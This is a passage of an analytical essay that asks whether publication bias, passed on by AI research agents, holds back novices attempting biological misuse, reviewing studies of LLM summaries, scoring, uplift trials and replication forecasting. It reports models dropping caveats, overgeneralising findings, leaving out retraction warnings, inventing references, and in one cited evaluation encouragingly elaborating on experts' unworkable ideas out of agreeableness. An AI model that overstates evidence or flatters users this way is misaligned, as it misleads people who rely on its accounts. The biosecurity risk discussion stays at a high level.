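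A null result is easier to miss when a paper tested several things and its abstract mentions only the one that worked. According to research Chauhan cites, standard searches can overlook negative findings for this reason. A person searching a database by keyword has the same problem, so an agent passes on the overstatement without adding to it, unless its search is worse than the novice's own.

Chauhan gives the example of ego depletion, the psychological theory that self-control runs down with use. A large replication by many laboratories found little support for it. An agent that retrieved only the earlier papers could design a plausible research programme around this discredited idea without inventing anything. This is a thought experiment, and a fairly easy case for an agent, because the failed replication is famous and a search would probably find articles about it. The fruit-fly claims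 in the previous section are harder because nobody published objections that a search could find.

Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) came closest to measuring how AI agents pass on overstatement, in *AI misuse of retracted literature*. They gave three chatbots the conclusions of 93 retracted stem cell papers and asked which study had reached each one.

| Model | Answers based on a retracted paper | Answers that mentioned the retraction | Answers with an invented reference |
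|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 74 | 46 | 5 |
| Grok 3 | 69 | 32 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 1 | 0 | 82 |

The questions were designed to lead to the retracted papers, so finding them was the right response. The error was not mentioning the retraction, and ChatGPT made it much less often than GPT-4o mini had in the earlier test. The reason could be web search, a better model or a question that pointed to one particular paper, but the study doesn't separate these. Chauhan cites the study as showing that the three models used 84 of the 93 papers. That seems to be the number used by at least one model, and it doesn't show how often the models gave a warning.

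Neither experiment shows whether agents retrieve too many positive results. To find out, researchers would need to compare the proportion of null results an agent retrieves with the known proportion in the collection it searches. Chauhan calls for benchmarks of this kind, but for now the claim that search favors positive results is an inference.

### Summaries that drop the caveats

There is much better evidence on what happens when a model summarises a paper. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) checked whether 4,900 summaries written by ten models made broader claims than the scientific abstracts and articles they summarised. A summary could broaden a claim by applying a result to people in general instead of only those in the study, changing the past tense to the present, or turning a finding into a recommendation.

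The table shows the share of texts with at least one such broad conclusion, for 100 medical abstracts and the summaries that some of the newer models wrote of them.

| Text | Simple request for a summary | Request that also forbade inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

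Telling a model not to introduce inaccuracies generally increased overstatement in its summaries, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception. Summaries by three Claude models and GPT-3.5 Turbo did not differ significantly from the originals in how broadly they generalized, but that doesn't prove they were faithful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew broad conclusions in 40% of its summaries, twice the rate in the abstracts, and even this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

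Peters and Chin-Yee also compared summaries from three of the models with those that specialists write for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The specialists' summaries were not significantly more likely than the original articles to draw broad conclusions, but the odds of the models' summaries doing so were nearly five times those of the specialists'. This supports the idea that AI can leave a reader worse off, though a novice without AI might instead read press releases and news stories, which often exaggerate too.

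A summary can broaden a claim without making it more positive. One abstract reported that caffeinated coffee *did* not cause significantly more of a certain kind of irregular heartbeat, and ChatGPT wrote that it *does* not. The change of tense counts as an overgeneralisation, but it exaggerates a null result. The study therefore shows that summaries lose caveats, which is slightly different from showing that they favour success.

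Lost caveats may matter more to someone with a practical aim. One abstract reported that the diabetes drug dulaglutide improved blood sugar in young people at two specific weekly doses over 26 weeks, with no effect on body-mass index. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug an effective and safe option for improving blood sugar in young people with the disease, omitting the doses, the time limit and the null result. Missing conditions are a more serious obstacle than inflated claims, as the previous section argued, and here the model removed conditions that the abstract had included. However, a user who knows that such conditions matter can ask for them or open the paper.

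The researchers finished testing in March 2025, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with models from 2026. Most of the newer models did worse than the older ones, so it would be rash to assume that the problem has since gone away. But the models differed so much from each other that applying the figures to current agents would also be rash. When the randomness of a model's output was set to its minimum, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower than at a typical setting, but ordinary chatbot users often can't change this setting.

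### Scoring that rewards confident text

An AI system that does research may generate dozens of hypotheses or drafts and use a language model to choose which to keep. If that model gives confident text higher scores, a bold claim about the yeast supplement will beat a cautious one based on the same evidence. Many literature agents may not have this stage, since they can answer a question without ranking alternatives. But scoring also happens during training, when raters compare answers. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest, but did not test, that raters may prefer confident answers to hedged ones, which would help explain why newer models overgeneralise more.

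In *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2026) looked for such a preference in 99,245 articles that British universities had submitted to a national assessment of research quality. About 17% of the abstracts contained one of 282 phrases that claim novelty, such as "the first attempt". ChatGPT gave these articles higher average scores in all four broad areas of research, but the difference was only about 0.1 points on a four-point scale.

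Papers that claim to be new may be more original, so this difference doesn't prove that the wording raised the scores. Kousha and Thelwall partly allowed for this by comparing each article's rank with the average mark that human assessors gave its department. Abstracts with novelty claims still tended to rank higher with ChatGPT, but a department's average is a poor measure of any one article's quality. *In which fields can ChatGPT detect journal article quality?* (2024) had already suggested that ChatGPT's scores rely on what authors claim in their abstracts.

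Experiments that change only the wording are more convincing, and Kousha and Thelwall review several from 2026. In one, researchers used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to rewrite 120 conference submissions so that their claims of novelty sounded bolder or more cautious. Five models then reviewed the papers. Bold versions generally scored higher than the originals and cautious ones lower, although the effect varied between models. In another, researchers repeatedly reworded the abstracts of 640 manuscripts in response to the manuscripts' scores, leaving the rest of each paper unchanged. Ratings from three models rose.

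Automated scoring therefore seems to reward confident presentation, including when recent models do the rewriting. But most of the papers came from machine learning, and the experiments varied how boldly authors described a finding. None tested whether a scorer would prefer a positive result to an equally well-supported null result, the preference that would most amplify publication bias.

### Combining the stages

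Chauhan's model starts with the null result gap, the difference between the share of claims that look successful in print and the share that hold up. In psychology the gap is 0.56 (0.92 − 0.36), with the 0.36 taken from an attempt to replicate 100 studies. Chauhan roughly estimates the gap at 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology.

The two medical estimates show how uncertain such figures are, since both rely on attempts to repeat laboratory cancer studies. Calculating the gap also means counting every failed replication as a false claim.

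The second part of the model is an amplification index, which multiplies together one number each for search, summaries and scoring:

1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 = 2.18

The 2.18 is supposed to measure how strongly the whole system overweights positive evidence. Chauhan treats the bias in the papers as the starting point, so training has no multiplier. For an agent that doesn't score alternatives, the index falls to 1.4 × 1.3 = 1.82.

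Chauhan took these multipliers from related research instead of measuring them in an agent. The 1.4 for search comes mainly from a study of social-science experiments, in which strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null ones. The null result gap already covers this filtering by journals and authors, so using it again for search risks counting the same bias twice. The 1.3 for summaries draws on Peters and Chin-Yee, whose measure counts exaggerated null results as well as exaggerated successes. The 1.2 for scoring draws on research on language models as judges, including GPT-4's tendency to prefer whichever of two answers comes first, a flaw unrelated to whether an answer is positive.

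Direct evidence shows that summaries lose caveats and that scorers reward bold wording, but the size of any resulting bias towards positive results is unknown. The effect of search is only inferred. For training, direct evidence shows that models fail to retain information about retractions, but it is still a hypothesis that they also overpredict how many experiments will succeed.

Multiplying the numbers also assumes that the stages act independently. Chauhan accepts that they probably don't, and argues that the true amplification may be higher because one-sided search results make a confident summary more likely. It could equally be lower, because the summary can't omit null results that the search has already missed.

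The index is hard to test because it doesn't correspond to anything an experiment could measure. If it were the factor by which the gap grows, psychology's gap would rise from 0.56 to 1.22, but a difference between two shares can't exceed 1. Chauhan calculates this 1.22 but describes it as a sign of saturation and stresses that the index is not a probability.

To illustrate the multipliers, we can apply them to the odds of success in the first section's yeast example, where the literature contained 18 successes and 8 failures.

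| Source of the estimate | Odds of success | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 experiments | 0.25 | 20% |
| Published papers | 2.25 | 69% |
| After search (× 1.4) | 3.15 | 76% |
| After the summary (× 1.3) | 4.10 | 80% |
| After scoring (× 1.2) | 4.91 | 83% |

On this reading, publication bias adds 49 percentage points to the apparent success rate and the agent adds another 14. Even if Chauhan's multipliers are right, most of the overstatement would reach a novice who read the papers without AI. The agent's 14 points could matter if they changed someone's decision, but a reader who already expects a method to work 69% of the time is likely to try it anyway.

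Chauhan also warns that the overstatement could grow. If agents' reports enter the literature, later agents may cite them as independent support for a claim that rests on the same few biased papers. Chauhan calls one version of this "replication laundering", because a repeated citation starts to look like a repeated experiment. The mechanism is plausible, but Chauhan concedes the evidence for it is structural rather than direct.

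A more basic limitation is that every multiplier in the model is defined as at least 1, so each stage can only preserve or increase the bias. A search for failed replications, or a summary that warned of likely inflation, would have a multiplier below 1. In the yeast example, if search multiplied the odds by 1.4 and the summary then halved them, the apparent success rate would fall to 61%, lower than the papers alone suggest. The index can't show whether agents correct biases, only how biases might compound in an agent that doesn't try to.

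## What happens when a novice acts on an overstated answer

A novice who acts on an overstated answer will probably fail at first, but that may not end the project. How much the overstatement sets the project back depends mostly on how many attempts the novice can make and whether they can tell what went wrong.

### A five-step project

Suppose a home brewer wants a beer that ferments faster, and the plan has five steps that must all work. An agent that repeats the published record tells the brewer that each step works 90% of the time, but the true rate is 50%. With one attempt at each step, the brewer expects a 59% chance of success (0.9⁵) but has a 3% chance (0.5⁵).

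Now suppose the brewer can see when a step has failed and repeat only that step. A step that works with probability p takes 1/p tries on average, so all five steps take 5/p. The brewer expects to need 5.6 tries but needs 10 on average, so the project takes longer but can still be finished.

In an intermediate case, the brewer can tell that the finished beer is wrong but not which step spoiled it, so every failure means starting again from the beginning. At the true rate, a complete five-step run works once in 32 attempts.

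| What the brewer can do | If each step worked 90% of the time | At the true rate of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Make one attempt at each step | 59% chance of success | 3% chance of success |
| See each failure and repeat that step | 5.6 tries on average | 10 tries on average |
| See only that the final product failed, and start again | 8.5 tries on average | 160 tries on average |

Overstatement stops people who get only one attempt or can't see that it failed, but it only delays people who can see the failure and try again. Knowing which step failed matters more than knowing the true odds. A brewer who believes the inflated 90% success rate but can see which step failed needs 10 tries, while one who knows the true rate but can't see which step failed needs 160.

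An inflated success rate can still ruin a project by leading the brewer to buy too few materials. Someone who trusts the 90% figure might buy enough for seven tries, expecting a 97% chance of finishing. At the true rate, seven tries give only a 23% chance. Buying enough for 14 tries would raise it to 91%, so the shortage is serious only if supplies are hard to replace.

These calculations assume that each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others. That is reasonable when a method works but gives variable results, but not when the published claim is false or the paper left out an essential condition, because the method will then fail every time. If half of the recommended methods always work and half never do, the average success rate is still 50%, but the chance that all five methods work stays at 3% however many times the novice repeats them.

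In that case the brewer needs different methods, because repeating the same one won't help. If the agent can keep suggesting alternatives, each with an even chance of being sound, the average returns to 10 tries. It would be higher in practice, since the brewer can't tell from one failure whether the method was bad or they carried it out badly. The length of the delay therefore depends on how good the agent's second and third suggestions are.

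### Novices in the laboratory

The trial by Hong and colleagues approximates the case with repeats fairly well. It ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions, and participants could attempt each of the five tasks as often as they liked. The organisers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and described the goals, but gave no protocols or technical instruction. Participants had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

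Three core tasks, done with materials assessed as low-risk, together represented producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). Most novices did not finish, even with unlimited attempts. If each attempt at a step had an even chance of working, and novices could see whether it had worked, far more of them should have finished, although a single attempt could take days.

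The trial was too small to measure the effect of AI precisely. Its designers planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and a separate panel of specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% credible interval, the range with a 95% chance of containing the true value under the model, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI might do anything from reducing the chance of success by about a quarter to more than doubling it. The estimated probability that it helps at all is 86%.

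The non-profit Active Site ran the trial, and its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, gives the rate for each task.

| Core task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 69% |
| B | 18% | 16% |
| C | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 7% | 5% |

If success at each task were independent of success at the others, multiplying the three rates would give about 1% without AI and 2% with it. The real figures are several times higher, so the same few people must have tended to succeed at every task. The five-step model ignores such differences between people, so it will underestimate the most able novices' chances of success. These novices matter more than the average novice when the concern is that even one person will succeed.

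The protective argument holds only if AI leaves novices worse off, and the trial gives little sign that it did. The share of novices who reached a given stage was higher in the AI group for 21 of the 22 stages that the team tracked, and in one task the AI group succeeded about six days sooner and with fewer attempts. If the models' errors caused delays, the models' help seems to have saved at least as much time.

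The participants also had some awareness of bad advice. Between the second week and the eighth, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. A novice who loses faith in a chatbot may still not know which of its answers was wrong, but may turn to other sources. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

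Many participants made little use of AI to work out what had gone wrong. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although the models could analyse images. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, suggests in reflections published by the AI evaluation group METR (2026) that trials like this may underestimate what AI can do because participants are slow to learn how to use it. That is plausible, but in the one task where the team could check, participants who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures, were not significantly more likely to succeed.

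### Where the wrong answers came from

Joe Torres's remark about plausible but wrong answers comes from an article in The Economist, *Bio hazards* (2026), which the Hindustan Times reprinted. Torres also says there that newer models seem less likely to hallucinate the kind of plausible errors his team saw. Hallucination normally means fabrication, so he was probably not describing claims the models had learned from overly positive papers.

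A later analysis of the participants' conversations and notebooks, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), supports this reading. It examined one core task in which participants had to make a choice at the computer before starting the laboratory work. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, the original study had recorded 56 as choosing correctly. But many of the 56 had requested several options, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones.

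In their last attempt, only 33 of the 60 people made the right choice, and only 29 of those also used a method that could have worked. Twelve of the 29 succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41%, instead of the 21% the original figures imply.

That weakens the idea that poor laboratory skill explains nearly all the failures. An earlier pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), started from the view that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge for untrained people. In this task, wrong answers on a screen seem to have stopped more people than the original analysis suggested. The 41% could be too high, though, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work.

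None of this is evidence that publication bias protects against misuse. The right choice depended on the specific materials the organisers supplied, so over-positive papers could not have caused the models' wrong advice. That advice also doesn't seem to have done much net harm, since 16% of the AI group completed this task, compared with 18% of the internet-only group.

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered, and that they handle badly written questions better. They expect future trials to find more uplift. If such errors held novices back, the obstacle will shrink as models improve, even if biologists keep publishing only successes. It is still unknown whether people using the newer models do better in the lab. Active Site planned to publish a follow-up trial later in 2026, but no results seem to be public yet.

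### Novices at the computer

Novices gained much more from AI in a study that involved no laboratory work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave people biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, usually did one longer task each, either with AI or with only the internet. The AI tools included Gemini Deep Research, a literature agent.

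Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They label the interval as an odds ratio, which is somewhat higher than a ratio of accuracies. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, a ratio of roughly 3.5.

Most answers were still wrong even with AI. The questions were deliberately hard, so 17% isn't the chance that an ordinary step in a practical plan will work. But if it were, a five-step plan with one attempt at each step would succeed about once in 7,000 times. Even if AI greatly increased a novice's chance of success, that chance could still be small.

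On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices with AI scored 28% and experts without it scored 22%. This comparison also needs care, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and the models alone often scored higher than the novices using them.

*Novice Uplift?*, a blog post about the study, criticizes the headline for going further than the evidence. It argues that most of the tasks were too benign to reveal much about weapons, except one on designing a virus. AI made no clear difference on that task, where participants scored 53% with it and 58% without. Zhang and colleagues think this is because they had given every participant the key paper, which left much less for AI to find. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so the result is hard to interpret.

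Novices in the study were badly overconfident, with or without AI. When they said they were 100% sure, those with AI were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for those without it. So novices are poor judges of their own answers, as the protective argument assumes, but AI slightly improved their judgment.

About 83% of the people with AI also tried to check its answers. This didn't necessarily help, because those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. On these questions, the models were usually more reliable than the novices who second-guessed them.

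Zhang and colleagues come close to the protective argument when they suggest that a plausible wrong answer may deter misuse better than a refusal, because a refusal sends people elsewhere while a wrong answer wastes their time. Their experiment did not test this, since it compared people with and without AI. A wrong answer also wastes time only until the person notices the error. People who try a plan in a laboratory often find out that it has failed, but people taking a computer-based test do not.

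### Why neither study isolates publication bias

Everyone in both studies worked from the same biased literature, whether they read it themselves or got it through a model. The experiments varied only access to AI, so they can show whether AI helps novices overall, but not whether novices would have done better if biologists had published their failures.

Measuring how much publication bias holds people back, and whether AI changes that, would take four groups working on a harmless project. Two would use the literature as it stands, one with an AI agent and one without. The other two would use the same literature with the missing failures added, again with and without an agent. The difference in results between the two kinds of literature would show the effect of publication bias, and comparing that difference with and without the agent would show whether AI increases or reduces the effect.

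Suppose that without an agent, 20% of people finish the project using the ordinary, biased literature and 30% finish using the complete literature. If the figures with an agent are 35% and 60%, the bias lowers the success rate by 10 percentage points without AI and by 25 with it. But the agent still raises the success rate of people who use the biased literature from 20% to 35%. The bias can therefore hold AI users back more than others without making AI safe.

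The project would have to be much easier than the core tasks in the Hong trial. When 19 people in 20 fail, mostly because they lack skill or a model invented something, the effect of the literature will be obscured by the other reasons for failing. The researchers would also need to trace each wrong answer to its source, and Righetti, in reflections for METR, mentions how difficult it is to find bad advice in hundreds of pages of conversation. The original trial cost $1.9 million with two groups.

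### Whether novices are the right people to study

Many biosecurity specialists think that focusing on novices misses the greater danger. A scientific contributor to the International AI Safety Report argued in an interview with the podcast host Wiblin that the field has been too fixated on novices and that the real danger lies with "mid-tier actors". Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-term Resilience, a London think-tank, told The Economist that she is particularly concerned about people with some expertise.

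The objection matters for publication bias because people with some training can reject bad advice before acting on it. Suppose that half of an agent's suggestions are sound, and that a trained brewer recognises 80% of the bad ones but wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones. Out of 100 suggestions, the brewer keeps 45 sound ones and 10 bad ones, so 82% of those kept are sound. This screening raises the chance of getting through five steps without a bad method from 3% to 37%. Overstated papers would then protect most against the people who were least likely to succeed anyway.

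Real experts filter less well than this when the plan is difficult. According to *Bio hazards*, Anthropic found that its Mythos and Opus models helped people with doctorates work much faster and write better protocols than those who had only the internet. Yet every protocol contained critical errors that would have made it fail. Anthropic's evaluators also found that when an expert proposed an unworkable idea, the model often elaborated on it encouragingly. That optimism came from the model's tendency to agree with the user, so a perfectly balanced literature would not remove it.

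But these were written plans, so they too show only a single attempt. An expert with a laboratory would run the protocol, see it fail and know much better than a novice what to change. The errors are reassuring about what AI can do on the first try, but much less reassuring about what a team could do if it kept working.

The main argument for studying novices is that there are so many of them. Righetti estimated that if AI raised the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a dangerous pathogen by 10 percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The estimate depends on expert judgement and a handful of historical cases, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but it shows how a modest gain spread over millions of people can add up.

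Transformer points out that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. This suggests that very few people with the skill to carry out an attack want to. That is a reason to care about novices, who are a much larger group and so will include more people who want to do harm. But it is also a reason for calm about both groups, because attacks may be rare for lack of desire rather than lack of skill.

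Forecasters seem to think that novices' skill affects the risk of a human-caused outbreak, but that the risk rises much less than proportionally with skill. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, they predicted that such an outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the Hong trial found a fivefold gain from AI.

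The distinction between novices and experts is also unclear. Half of the novices in the Hong trial were studying or had studied a biological science, and four-fifths were undergraduates. In his reflections on the trial, Righetti accepts that it directly addressed only one kind of threat, and he wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now. He expects these to be harder because experts are difficult to recruit and success in original research is difficult to define.

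Well-funded groups are the strongest reason to look beyond novices. They can afford more attempts, as well as the instruments and trained staff to detect failures, so an inflated success rate would probably delay them but not stop them.

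## Whether agents can tell overstated claims from sound ones

A novice whose first method fails needs the agent to choose the next one better than someone picking at random from the literature would.

An agent can correct for overstatement by applying a flat discount, which means lowering its confidence in every claim by the same amount, or by discriminating, which means rating sound claims higher than overstated ones. A flat discount is easy to apply, but it doesn't help the agent choose which method to try. The counterargument depends on discrimination, which is much harder.

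### What a flat discount can do

SCORE, a research programme funded by the US military's research agency, DARPA, provides a recent estimate of how large the discount should be. The programme's paper *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers. The median effect, measured as a correlation where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one, was 0.25 in the original papers and 0.10 in the replications.

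Some of this drop was inevitable, because the team repeated only experiments that had given positive results. But an agent's user is also reading mostly positive results, so the agent should allow for the whole drop. For claims like these, it could multiply every published effect size by 0.4.

Suppose an agent does the same with three supplements that are supposed to make yeast grow faster.

| Supplement | Published gain | After the discount | True gain |
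|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 12% | 3% |
| B | 20% | 8% | 18% |
| C | 10% | 4% | 3% |

The discounted gains and the true gains both average 8%, so the discounted gains are right on average. But the agent still ranks A first, and a brewer who follows its advice will waste time on a supplement that barely works.

A flat discount can still improve some decisions. It may persuade the brewer not to start, or to buy materials for 14 tries instead of seven. It can also change how plans with different numbers of steps rank. If papers report a 60% success rate for a one-step plan and 90% for each step of a four-step plan, the four-step plan looks slightly better, with a 66% chance of success overall. If the agent multiplies every rate by 0.6, the one-step plan has a 36% chance and the four-step plan only 9%. An agent that only discounts will therefore steer people towards plans with fewer steps.

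The ranking of effects by their published size is also somewhat informative. In SCORE, larger original effects tended to have larger replication effects, with a rank correlation of 0.43, close to the 0.47 in the cancer project. A flat discount on every published effect preserves this ranking but doesn't improve it.

### Simple ways to discriminate

An agent could try to improve on the published ranking by trusting some fields or publication years more than others. In SCORE, the share of papers that replicated ranged from 42.5% to 63.1% across six disciplines, but differences of this size could easily have arisen by chance. The year of publication made no significant difference either. An agent that discounted claims by field or year would therefore have discounted them all by nearly the same amount.

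Another approach is to check a paper's calculations. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) had language models reanalyse the data behind 180 published studies and compared the results with the original findings. They concluded that models could screen papers for problems but could not replace expert judgement.

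This kind of check shows whether the same data give the same answer, not whether new data would. It is also often impossible. *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), the Center for Open Science's overview of SCORE, reports that the data were available for only 24% of 600 papers. SCORE's measures of credibility were also only weakly related to one another, so correct calculations are fairly weak evidence that a finding will replicate.

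*A metric of knowledge as information compression reflects reproducibility predictions*, a paper about biomedical experiments, notes that the type of method and the strength of the original evidence seem to be linked to replication in the social sciences. But these cues account for only a modest part of the variation, and may not be useful in other fields.

### Human and automated forecasts in SCORE

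SCORE also tested whether people and machines could predict which claims would replicate. Of the 164 papers, 49% replicated by the most common criterion, a significant effect in the same direction as the original. Someone who gave the same answer for every paper would therefore be right about half the time, and a forecaster has to do better than that to show any ability to tell which claims will replicate.

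Two teams, repliCATS and Replication Markets, collected forecasts from people. repliCATS had small groups discuss each claim before giving an estimate. Replication Markets ran surveys and prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out if a claim replicates, so the price serves as a forecast. The Center for Open Science gives success rates of 76% and 78% for the two methods, each on its most favorable measure.

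*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (Mody et al.) reports lower median accuracies of 73% for Replication Markets and 68% for repliCATS. The forecasts were checked against only 37 replications, so a method that scored 73% could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 57% to 85%. The New York Times (2026) reports that experts were also right about three-quarters of the time in a comparison with 132 replications.

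Both methods had a median AUC of 0.76. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen claim that replicated was rated higher than a randomly chosen claim that didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Discounting every claim equally can't improve AUC because it doesn't change how the claims rank.

Other recent evidence on human forecasters is weaker. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, found a correlation of 0.43 between market prices and outcomes, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.69. The correlation for survey answers was 0.26, with an interval that included zero. They called the evidence suggestive and noted that repeating an experiment is much more informative.

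The three automated systems in SCORE did worse than the people. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that the systems matched the general pattern of experts' ratings modestly well but "failed to discriminate" between claims that replicated and claims that didn't. The teams had designed the systems to predict what experts would say, using methods such as simulated markets and maps of how concepts relate.

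This was disappointing after earlier results. In *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019) had trained statistical models that predicted with 70% accuracy whether findings in psychology and economics would replicate, and with 71% accuracy in a test on new replications. Brian Nosek, who runs the Center for Open Science and helped lead SCORE, told The New York Times that AI was picking up "some kind of signal" but would have to become much more accurate to be used on its own.

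Experts may also know things that no system can read. The fruit-fly researchers were suspicious of 31 claims and proved right about all of them. They had often heard from colleagues that a result wouldn't replicate.

### How the Brier score works

Accuracy and AUC both ignore how confident a forecaster is. The Brier score, which the Center for Open Science used in its later contest, takes confidence into account. It is the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes:

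Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim replicates and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the claim replicates and 0.64 if it fails. Forecasting 50% every time scores 0.25, which is the baseline for a forecaster who knows nothing about the claims.

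Suppose a set of claims falls into two groups of equal size. In the stronger group 70% replicate, and in the weaker group 30% do, so half replicate overall.

| Forecaster | Forecast for the stronger group | Forecast for the weaker group | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the papers' optimism | 90% | 90% | 0.41 |
| Applies a flat discount | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Discriminates | 70% | 30% | 0.21 |
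| Discriminates but is too hopeful | 95% | 55% | 0.27 |

The flat discount improves the score most, although it doesn't help in choosing a claim. Telling the groups apart lowers the score by only another 0.04 but raises the chance of picking a sound claim from 50% to 70%.

The Center for Open Science explains these differences by splitting the score into three parts. Uncertainty reflects how hard the task is, and is highest when half the claims replicate. Resolution, which is how well the forecasts separate claims that replicate from those that don't, lowers the score, and calibration error raises it. For the too-hopeful forecaster, uncertainty is 0.25, resolution is 0.04 and calibration error is 0.0625 (the square of 25 percentage points), which gives 0.25 − 0.04 + 0.0625 = 0.2725.

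This forecaster gets a worse Brier score than someone who knows nothing, but is just as good at choosing claims as the well-calibrated one. Subtracting 25 percentage points from every forecast would fully correct the calibration. An agent with a poor Brier score may therefore still give useful recommendations to someone who only wants to know what to try first.

### The replication contest

The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) was a public contest for automated forecasts of whether research claims would replicate. In the first round, ten teams received 132 claims from social and behavioural science, with details of each paper and its main statistics, and hundreds of earlier replication results for training. They could use language models, agents or any other automated method. The outcomes came from SCORE, which had not yet published them, so the teams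 couldn't look up the answers.

In the first round, every team did worse than a constant forecast of 50%. For the second round, the Center gave teams the first round's outcomes to learn from and another 130 claims from SCORE to forecast. Each team's best forecasts beat the baseline. The third round used claims about health behaviour from a different replication project, and the results were mixed.

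| Round | Claims scored | Share that replicated | Teams that beat the baseline | Replication rate, top-rated and bottom-rated fifths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 52% | 0 of 10 | 4 points apart |
| 2 | 130 | 55% | 15 of 15 | 78% and 33% |
| 3 | 41 | 46% | 8 of 15 | 61% and 29% |

The last column matters most to the counterargument because it shows how much someone would gain by following the forecasts. They would have gained almost nothing in the first round, but in the second, the highest-rated claims were more than twice as likely to replicate as the lowest-rated.

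According to the abstract of *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a paper on the first two rounds, the median AUC also rose from 0.53 to 0.66 and the median accuracy from 51% to 63%. That accuracy is still modest, since predicting that every claim in the second round would replicate would have been right 55% of the time. Even so, the improvement was enough for the best systems to match or beat earlier attempts to predict the same claims, depending on the comparison.

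In the third round, the forecasts separated strong claims from weak ones nearly as well as before, so this ability seems to have carried over fairly well to a new source. Calibration got worse, however. The Center for Open Science suggests that the teams had become used to the higher replication rates of the earlier rounds. If so, many of their forecasts were too optimistic, and lowering them all by the same amount would have corrected part of the error.

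The third round covered only 41 claims, though. A fifth of that is about eight, so for a single team the difference between 61% and 29% would be roughly five successes versus two. The Center also counted only each team's best-scoring set of forecasts, which inflates the results a little. It wants Brier scores consistently below 0.20 before anyone relies on automated forecasts. When half the claims replicate, a well-calibrated forecaster would need to separate them into groups with replication rates of about 72% and 28% to reach that score.

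### What this much discrimination is worth

The last two rounds provide an estimate of how much an agent would help the home brewer with the five-step project. The estimates in the table count a replicated claim as a working step and assume that the agent can always suggest another method with the same rating if one fails.

| How the brewer picks methods | Chance that one attempt at each step succeeds | Average tries if the brewer can see each failure |
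|---|---|---|
| At random, round 2 (55% work) | 5% | 9.1 |
| From the top-rated fifth, round 2 (78% work) | 29% | 6.4 |
| At random, round 3 (46% work) | 2% | 10.9 |
| From the top-rated fifth, round 3 (61% work) | 8% | 8.2 |

Someone with only one attempt at each step gains a lot, because small improvements at each step multiply. With the second round's forecasts, the chance of success is almost six times as high. A brewer who can see failures and try again saves only 25% to 30% of the tries. Even an imperfect ability to tell overstated claims from sound ones therefore weakens the protection that biased papers provide most for people who can't retry, though they would still fail most of the time.

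Forecasting matters less when experiments are quick and easy to run. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) notes that most AI agents that do machine-learning research decide which ideas to keep by testing all of them. Those tests take only computer time, whereas a laboratory experiment can take weeks, so good forecasts are more useful in biology.

### Markets that combine people and algorithms

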